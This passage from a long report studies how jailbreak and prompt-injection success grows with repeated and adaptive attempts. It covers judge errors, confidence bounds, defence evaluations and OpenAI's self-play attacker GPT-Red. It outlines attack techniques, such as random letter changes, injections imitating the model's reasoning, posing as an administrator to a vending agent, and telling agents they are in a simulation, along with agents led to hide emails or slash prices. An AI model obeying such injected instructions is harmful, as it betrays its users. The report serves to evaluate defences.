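In their tests, this predicted success after 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of under two percentage points.

Two attacks can differ in both a and their single-attempt success rate, so their success curves can cross. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals succeeded less often on one attempt than a model trained to write adversarial endings, but more often by 15 attempts. A test with one attempt per request would have ranked these attacks incorrectly for a persistent attacker.

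### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the security company Gray Swan ran the test. It took the attacks from a competition in which thousands of experts had tried to break leading models, and selected ones that worked against several models.

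If every target had the same p of 4.7%, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first prediction is fairly close, but the second is 36 points too high. The obvious explanation is that the targets differ in difficulty, so the attacks soon broke the easy ones and most later attempts were against hard ones.

The three averages do not determine how the targets differ, so the table compares the averages with the results expected under three simple assumptions about those differences. We chose the Beta parameters, a = 0.367 and b = 7.44, to match the published figures at 1 and 100 attempts.

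| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published result** | **4.7%** | **33.6%** | **63.0%** | **not given** |
| Every target has p = 4.7% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Beta distribution | 4.7% | 27.5% | 63.0% | 83.8% |
| 63% of targets have p = 7.5%, the rest have p = 0 | 4.7% | 34.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The mixture with unbreakable targets fits best, although it is surely too simple, since the breakable targets are unlikely to be equally hard to break. A Beta distribution allows p to take any value up to 1, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found that the easiest request in a jailbreak test often had a p of only about 0.1 or 0.01, so its fits needed an extra parameter for the maximum p.

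The assumptions lead to very different predictions beyond 100 attempts. To break 95% of the targets, an attacker would need 63 attempts on each if p were constant, and roughly 25,000 if p followed the Beta distribution. If 37% of the targets were unbreakable, no number of attempts would be enough.

### Zero or nearly zero

If a share z of the targets has a p of exactly zero, the success rate levels off:

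ASR@k = (1 − z) × (1 − average failure of the remaining targets).

The attack success curve for a system immune in only some scenarios would therefore level off below 100%. But a curve can also have a flat stretch because some targets take a million attempts to break.

The Beta model cannot distinguish these cases because it assigns zero probability to p = 0. It therefore always predicts that every target will eventually be compromised. This prediction follows from the model's assumptions and should not count as evidence against immunity.

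In Gray Swan's test, a p of zero would mean only that none of the selected attacks worked on a target. Anthropic wrote that the model was not immune and that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats targets that no attempt broke as censored observations, as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. The chance of success per attempt, p, is probably small for these targets, but nobody knows how small. Leaving them out makes a model look weaker than it is. For Llama 3.1 8B, it would have roughly doubled the typical estimate of p, from about 6% to 13%.

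### From a power law to exponential growth

A power law is relatively good news for a defender, because the attacker needs many more attempts for each further gain. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack removes this advantage. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which an automated search had added an adversarial string. (They call this prompt injection, but in the terms used here it is a jailbreak.)

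Their explanation depends on the hardest targets. Let m be the lowest value that p approaches on any target. If m is zero, some targets are almost perfectly safe, and the failure rate can follow a power law indefinitely. If m is above zero, every target has a chance of at least m of falling on each attempt. We can then split each target's chance of surviving an attempt into two factors, (1 − m) and (1 − q), where q measures how much easier the target is than the hardest ones. Averaged over targets, this gives

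average failure ≈ C × k^(−a) × (1 − m)^k.

The power law comes from the spread of q, as before. The last factor is close to 1 while k is well below 1/m, so it has little effect. Once k passes 1/m, that factor dominates and the failure rate falls sharply.

In the invented mixture above, the attacker's average failure rate was 65% after ten attempts, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. If an adversarial string gives every target an extra 1% chance of being broken on each attempt, the failure rate falls to 59% after ten attempts, 12% after 100 and less than 0.001% after 1,000. The string has little effect on a short test but removes almost all the protection against a long attack.

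Halder and colleagues found this bend in the curve for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, when they added adversarial strings. For a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack. That fits their account, in which the string should have almost no effect on some requests to a well-defended model.

Biroli doubts that the bend reflects a property of the model. Any finite set of test requests has a hardest one, with some p above zero unless it is unbreakable. After enough attempts, it is the only request left unbroken, and the average failure rate then falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. Biroli tested this by averaging over random subsets of different sizes drawn from 400 harmful requests. The bend came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set causes it.

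Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent. In *Escaping Alignment*, the logarithm of a request's chance of success approximately follows a bell curve, so there are fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The exponent should therefore keep rising as attempts increase. In the measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A tester who fitted a fixed power law to the first 100 attempts would underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who makes 10,000.

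The two accounts share the same mathematics but differ on whether the lowest p is a property of the model under attack or of the particular test set. Biroli's evidence comes from models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, attacked mostly with random noise, and the theory does not cover the automated search methods that Halder and colleagues used. Repeating their experiment with many more requests would help settle this. If the bend stayed at the same number of attempts, that would support their explanation.

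### Attempts that depend on one another

All the formulas so far assume that attempts on a given target are independent. Reusing the same wording breaks this assumption. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always work on a target and the other 99% never do. Someone who tries 100 random wordings once each has a 63% chance of at least one success, while someone who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance. The average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases.

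Real wordings fall between these extremes, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If an attacker tries N wordings and collects M answers to each, the chance of success on one target is

1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N,

where p now depends on the wording. Biroli measured how quickly repeats lose their value, using random alterations of a request as the wordings. By these estimates, diminishing returns set in after about 15 answers to the same version for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but after only about two for Llama 3.1 8B. A test that reports "100 attempts" without counting the distinct wordings could therefore describe very different attacks. The same applies when a hundred people copy one jailbreak from a forum, since their attempts will tend to succeed or fail together.

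Learning can have the opposite effect. An adaptive attacker's chance of success may rise from one attempt to the next, so the single p has to be replaced with a series:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k).

Here p₂ is the chance that the second attempt works after the first has failed, and so on. If the chance starts at 0.1% and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise it by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of success within 50 attempts is 73%, compared with 5% without learning.

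In a test of several targets, learning raises the attacker's chances on later attempts, while the early loss of the easy targets lowers them because the harder ones remain. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against Shade, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, Shade's success rate was 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. A constant p of 0.3% would have given 45% over 200 attempts. Shade may have learned a good deal on some targets, but not enough to offset the difficulty of the remaining ones.

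*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares several kinds of attack by the computing resources they use, including attacks that refine their own prompts. It models attack success as a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off towards a ceiling. The Opus 4.5 mixture with unbreakable targets has the same shape. Learning and unequal difficulty can produce similar curves, so we can't tell from the shape alone which of them caused it.

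### Mistakes by the judge

Tests with thousands of attempts usually rely on a program, often another language model, to decide which attempts succeeded. Suppose this judge wrongly marks a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false success on a target after k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The false success rate grows with repeated attempts just as the success rate of a real attack does. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attacks for successes. Against a system that nobody had broken, it would report a success rate of 39.5% after 50 attempts per target and 87% after 200. A system that is immune to attack could therefore look badly vulnerable. The problem gets worse as models improve, because there are fewer true successes and more failures to misjudge.

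Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak and collected 100 answers to each. Their check for stock refusal phrases, which had greatly exaggerated the success of the translation attack, counted a success on every request. A classifier trained on human preferences counted successes on 80% of the requests, and their language model judge counted them on 50%. One of the researchers then informally checked answers and found real successes on about 42% of the requests. Some of the other answers were incoherent text containing words from the request.

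Biroli had people check a sample of 500 answers without seeing the automated judges' verdicts. They found harm in only 14% of the answers that one judge had flagged, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. They also found harm in about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed.

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misclassifies one strange answer will probably misclassify similar ones, so errors may cluster on a few targets. The formula would then overstate the problem. Testers can also check the flagged successes by hand, which takes far less work than reading every answer. For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a judge that sometimes raised false alarms but missed almost no real successes, so the reported success rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

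### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts with the same p, judges them all correctly, and sees no successes. This would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains plausible, we can set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero successes in 100 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on p, and zero in 1,000 gives about 0.3%. The true value may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

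The bound is less reassuring than it looks if attackers can try as often as the tester did. If p is 3/n, an attacker who makes n attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So even after 1,000 failed attacks in testing, the next person to try 1,000 times could still have a 95% chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, a tester needs about 300 × k attempts without a success, or about 300,000 if the attacker has 1,000 attempts.

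What the tester counts also matters. In another of Anthropic's tests, Shade attacked Opus 4.5 while the model operated a computer. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, no attack succeeded in any scenario, even after 200 attempts at each. The test's non-zero results after 200 attempts, such as 28.6% and 85.7%, are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests there were 14 scenarios. That would make 2,800 attempts in total, and the rule of three would put p below about 0.1%.

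But 200 attempts on one scenario are weak evidence about a different one. An estimate of the share of similar scenarios that Shade could break within 200 attempts rests on a sample of 14. The approximation is rough for a sample that small, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 19%. Anthropic did not treat the result as proof of immunity, and said it would develop stronger adaptive attacks for future tests.

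## Repeated-sampling experiments on jailbreaks

Shade made at most 200 attempts at each scenario. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, using an attack that takes no skill. A program randomly changes letters and capitals in a request, sends it to the model, and repeats this with new changes until it gets a harmful answer or runs out of attempts. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers then read every answer it had flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

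### From 100 attempts to 10,000

GPT-4o eventually gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. When the researchers sent each request only once, unchanged, Sonnet complied with 0.6% of them and Gemini with none, so a test with one attempt per request would have made both models look almost perfectly safe.

Much of the success came within the first 100 attempts per request, which brought the success rate to 41% against Sonnet and 50% against GPT-4o. Running the attack to that point on GPT-4o cost $9.

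The random changes mattered more than the repetition. With 500 attempts, they produced a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of resending the unchanged request. But versions that worked were usually unreliable, and succeeded again only about 30% of the time on average when resent. Adding a fixed introduction designed to weaken refusals cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate against Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. Used alone, the introduction worked on only 6.3% of requests.

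Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text requests, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. Against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, success seemed to level off, but the procedure caused this plateau. The program stopped trying a request as soon as the judge flagged a success. If a person later rejected the flag, the request counted as a failed attack, even if most of its attempts were unused.

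### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all these models and added defences around the new ones. Anthropic introduced classifiers against jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to its ChatGPT agent that July. Some models benefited less than others. Feng and colleagues tried random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from April 2025, and an automatic judge scored the attack as successful on 93% of the HarmBench requests within 1,000 attempts.

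*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the flagship models of July 2026 for universal jailbreaks, single methods that defeat the safeguards on most requests in a forbidden area. The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, which combine in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced attacker. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or about cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that failed on more than half.

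| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

At these rates, an attacker choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, while the expert's choices worked more than three times out of four. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. In a hand-checked sample, the automatic judges missed about 24% of real successes and counted about 2% of failures as successes, so the true counts may be higher.

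The zeros are an improvement on 2024, but they are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. By the rule of three, even with no successes in 1,000 random combinations, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal, and 0.3% would be 300,000 or more. Timm and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adjust to the target's answers, which they say can be particularly effective against the strongest models.

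### Forecasts from small samples

Predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 would save testers a great deal of money. To test this, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each HarmBench request for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. Given 100 of those attempts, their SABER method was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that extrapolates from each request's observed success rate.

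The simpler method underestimates attack success because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. For random letter changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77% success after 1,000 attempts and SABER predicted 89%. The true figure was 93%. SABER's predictions were more often too low than too high, which is the more dangerous error for a defender.

In the same data, the model trained to write adversarial endings led on the first attempt, but random letter changes later overtook it. After 1,000 attempts, the trained model had succeeded on 75% of requests, 18 points behind random letter changes. It had been trained on HarmBench, so the test if anything favoured it. Its endings worked quickly on the easy requests, but it made slow progress on the rest.

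Biroli extended the forecasts to 10,000 attempts on two of Alibaba's small Qwen models, using 400 requests from another collection, AdvBench. His method's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta distribution was off by 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other. But his method needs more data than this comparison shows. He fitted it to 30,000 answers per request, 300 for each of 100 altered versions.

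### Effort measured in computation

Counting attempts gives a random change of capitals the same weight as a long search by another language model. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, by Xiangwen Wang, Ananth Balashankar and Varun Chandrasekaran, instead measures attacks by the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs. It compares attacks that optimise a string of text, attacks in which a model refines its own prompts, attacks that sample many prompts and keep the best, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate prompts over many generations.

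*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes the usual count as two operations per token for each of the model's parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters would use about 8 trillion operations on 500 tokens. If an attack also calculates how each token affects the result, that step adds about twice as many operations. The total includes operations by any models that write the prompts or judge the answers.

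On this scale, attacks that refine prompts in ordinary language were generally the most efficient, ahead of those that optimise strings. Misinformation was usually easier to obtain than other harmful material.

Computation is an imperfect measure of effort. Copying a jailbreak from a website takes almost no computation, so the attack would appear effortless even if its inventor worked on it for a long time. The amount of computation also depends on the size of the target model, which companies often keep secret.

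### Attackers weaker than their targets

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) varied the attacker's ability instead. It paired language models as attackers and targets in more than 500 combinations, and gave each attacker 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Attack success followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the gap between the two models' capabilities. It was low when the target was much more capable than the attacker, high when the attacker was much more capable, and changed fastest in between.

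If the curve holds, writing jailbreaks by hand will get harder as models improve, because human ability stays roughly the same. But attackers can also use better models. The curve describes attacks that imitate human persuasion, and we can infer little from it about random letter changes, which require no ability.

### Early successes against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first published in June 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. Five models from different companies judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four confirmed.

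| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which revises prompts after each answer | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The tree search ran for up to three steps and tried several prompts at each. The first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the numbers of confirmed successes, 393 and 685, so they are not directly comparable. Franco concludes that further steps gain an attacker little.

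Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the tree search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded about 10% of the time against each model. Franco therefore attributes most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to its refusal to engage. Returning an empty response is still a defence, but an attacker might get around it by trying again if the empty responses are partly random.

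The newest model did worst overall, but Franco used a different attacking model against it, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The success rates also depend on how many judges must agree. If all five had to, the combined rate for tree search and persuasion would fall from 5.8% to 1.4% for Opus 4.8, and from 2.7% to 0.8% for Fable 5.

These successes are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for either model. Franco counted any single success, on subjects ranging from insults to malware, while FAR.AI required the same method to work on three-quarters of the requests in a dangerous area.

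### Steady growth or early saturation?

Hughes and colleagues found that attack success kept growing up to 10,000 attempts, whereas Franco found that it slowed after one or two steps. These findings differ less than they seem to, because in Hughes's 2024 experiment between 53% and 71% of the eventual successes against Claude and GPT models came in the first 100 attempts, or 1% of the total.

An attack success rate that follows a power law can also appear to have levelled off. If we fit the kind of curve Hughes and colleagues used to Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts, it gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000 and 93% at a million. Most of that curve would look nearly flat on a graph with a linear scale.

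The experiments also differed in what they counted as an attempt. Franco ran one tree search per request, so its 5% for Fable 5 is an ASR@1 where one attempt is a whole search. Later steps in a search build on earlier prompts, and a weak attacker may soon run out of ideas. A fresh search or a more capable attacker might succeed where the first search failed. Another of Franco's attacks allowed 12 rounds of revision and succeeded on only 7.7% of the requests it tried against Opus 4.8. This is some evidence of a real slowdown, though that test covered only part of the request set.

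It is still unclear whether any requests are unbreakable. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, even though the targets were small open models. Repeating Franco's tree search hundreds of times on each request would test current models more directly, but it would be expensive. Franco abandoned one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 because of the cost.

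### Requests, judges and bans

The agreement between these studies is less convincing because Hughes and colleagues, Feng and colleagues and the capability study all drew requests from HarmBench. In the 2024 experiment, requests that were hard to get one model to answer also tended to be hard with other models, with rank correlations usually between 0.6 and 0.8. The studies' similar curves may therefore partly reflect the same mixture of easy and hard requests.

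Automatic judges can also recognise a compliant answer more easily than a correct one. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether the instructions would work. Franco's judges assessed only answers that a first scoring model had flagged, so they could remove false successes but not recover missed ones.

None of the experiments measured what happens when a company suspends the attacker's account. Trying each of the 159 requests 10,000 times would take up to 1.59 million messages, which an operator would almost certainly notice. A limit of 100 attempts per request would have cut the success rate against Sonnet from 78% to 41%.

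## Tests by attackers who learn from each failure

An adaptive attacker uses the result of each failed attempt to improve the next, unlike a program that changes letters at random. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, gave one language model a fixed number of attempts to make another break its instructions. In one version the attacker wrote every attempt from scratch, and in the other it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Revising succeeded more often for the same number of attempts, and its advantage grew as that number rose. A model that resists thousands of random variations may therefore fail much sooner against an attacker who revises.

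### Why known attacks are a weak test

Suppose the developers of the homework tutor discover that pupils get essays by asking for a scene in which a character reads one aloud. They train the tutor to refuse such scenes, repeat the old requests, and find that none of them works. But they have tested the defence only on attacks written before it existed. A pupil who meets the new refusal will try something else, perhaps asking for a radio script, or for a "correction" that expands a single sentence to 800 words.

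Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a convention from 19th-century cryptography. MELON, a published defence against prompt injection, shows why. It runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the material, so MELON flags it as an injection.

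In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON with a program that revises its injections. Without any information about the defence, the program succeeded in 76% of cases against one model. When the researchers gave it a full description of MELON, it soon began writing injections that told the model to ignore them if it was only summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

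### Twelve defences, revisited

MELON was one of 12 defences in the study, which was by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences had been reported by their developers to have attack success rates close to zero. Three of the defences change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks, and four are separate filters. The remaining two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

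The attackers all worked in a loop, proposing some attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and revising those. One automated method calculated which tokens to swap. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. In a third, which imitated evolution, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising injections, a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best went into the next round of rewriting. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

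Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time. Two other defences that rely on training, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, failed in every case.

The next table compares a fixed attack with the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a public test environment where agents handle simulated messages, bookings and files. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

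| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
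| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search succeeded in three-quarters of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios, though a tester who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence. Half of the successful searches took 58 attempts or fewer against GPT-5 Mini, and 13 or fewer against Gemini.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that none of the defences is robust, which is right if robust means able to withstand a determined attacker. Some still made attacks harder. PIGuard did best overall, though it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of successful attempts against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4% in the single scenario tested. A reduction that large would matter a great deal against attackers who get only a few attempts. The researchers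 deliberately didn't examine how well the defences work against such attackers, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, however much effort it took.

People did better than the software. In 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favors people, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

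### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A larger competition in late 2025 measured how much leading models differed. Gray Swan ran it with support from several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages.

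Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Opus in 13. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models.

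They describe these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. This seems too strong, because competitors were still succeeding at a steady rate when the competition closed and would presumably have found more attacks with more time. However, most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more vulnerable.

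Competitors could score repeatedly in the same scenario, and their successes against Opus, about 60 in roughly 12,000 attempts, all came from those 13 scenarios. The total number of successes can therefore rise at a steady rate while the share of scenarios broken levels off, as the earlier mathematics would lead us to expect.

Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. So practising on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one, at least with attacks like these, but anyone who finds a way past the strongest model can probably use it against the rest.

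A single idea can also work against many targets. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical attacks telling agents that they were inside a simulation. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attack that spreads so easily threatens many systems, but it also gives every developer the same clear example to train against.

### Training an attacker and its targets together

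Adversarial training had a mixed record before language models. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon failed against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did make it robust, but only against the kinds of attack included. The three training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had relied on attacks prepared by simple rules or limited searches.

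OpenAI has tried to do for language models what worked for images. Its automated attacker for the Atlas browser, which devised the resignation email described earlier, was an early step. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and found that it could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained the browser agent on attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users.

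GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it had spent on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. The method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve by competing with each other. One round goes like this:

1. The training software picks a task, such as researching a topic on the web, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
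2. It chooses one place where the attacker can insert text, such as a search result, and a malicious goal, such as sending a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did, and revises. It can repeat this many times before submitting a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
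5. The defender meets the final attack in the middle of its task and carries on.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender pursues the malicious goal. The defender earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.
7. The software adjusts both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

The second half of the defender's reward matters because an agent could otherwise avoid every attack by giving up whenever a document looked odd. Using several defenders with different weaknesses also matters, because the attacker has to find out what works on each. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Many of the attacks that an early version of the attacker devised for one of nine defenders failed when Wallace and colleagues tried them on the other eight.

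On a copy of the Gray Swan competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026). Part of this gap comes from feedback. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did far better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red's training added another large improvement. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

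OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real vending machine business in its own office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs ran the machine, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a close simulation of it to practise on. After trying many messages on the simulation, it attacked the live agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a product worth more than $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and to cancel another customer's order. Because GPT-Red had practised on the simulation, its failed attempts never reached the live system, where someone might have noticed them.

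### What GPT-5.6 gained

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's injections alongside ordinary tasks. In one class of attack, the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it has already reached. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack independently. It is a realistic threat, since human competitors also used it, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI reports that such attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

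The largest gains were against direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of this kind, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found that these gains came without a loss of general ability or an increase in needless refusals.

Indirect injection was harder to prevent. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in a set taken from the competition, but GPT-Red's own attacks on the same scenarios still succeeded slightly less than 4% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure at about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had a 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would need 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 1,400 at a rate of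 0.05%. The actual number of attempts needed could be much higher, because some scenarios are surely harder to attack than others.

These results are the best evidence so far that training can keep up with a strong adaptive attacker. A model trained on one generation of attacks became far more resistant to an attacker that could try out and revise its injections, while remaining useful. The work of Nasr and colleagues gave no reason to expect this, given how badly the earlier training defences had done.

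But OpenAI trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5, and then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust individual attacks to GPT-5.6 but was not trained further against it. The 0.05% figure therefore measures resistance to an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had already had a chance to learn.

Wallace and colleagues also ran tests that differed more from the training material. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some collections of tasks out of training, including all those in which the model worked as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. The attacks were unusually strong, and scoring errors made a perfect result impossible in some tests. Still, a failure rate of 11% or more is far higher than 0.05%, which suggests that much of the protection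 depends on how closely a new attack resembles those used in training.

GPT-Red also had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the results are most informative about prompt injection in text. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

### When a large collection repeats one attack

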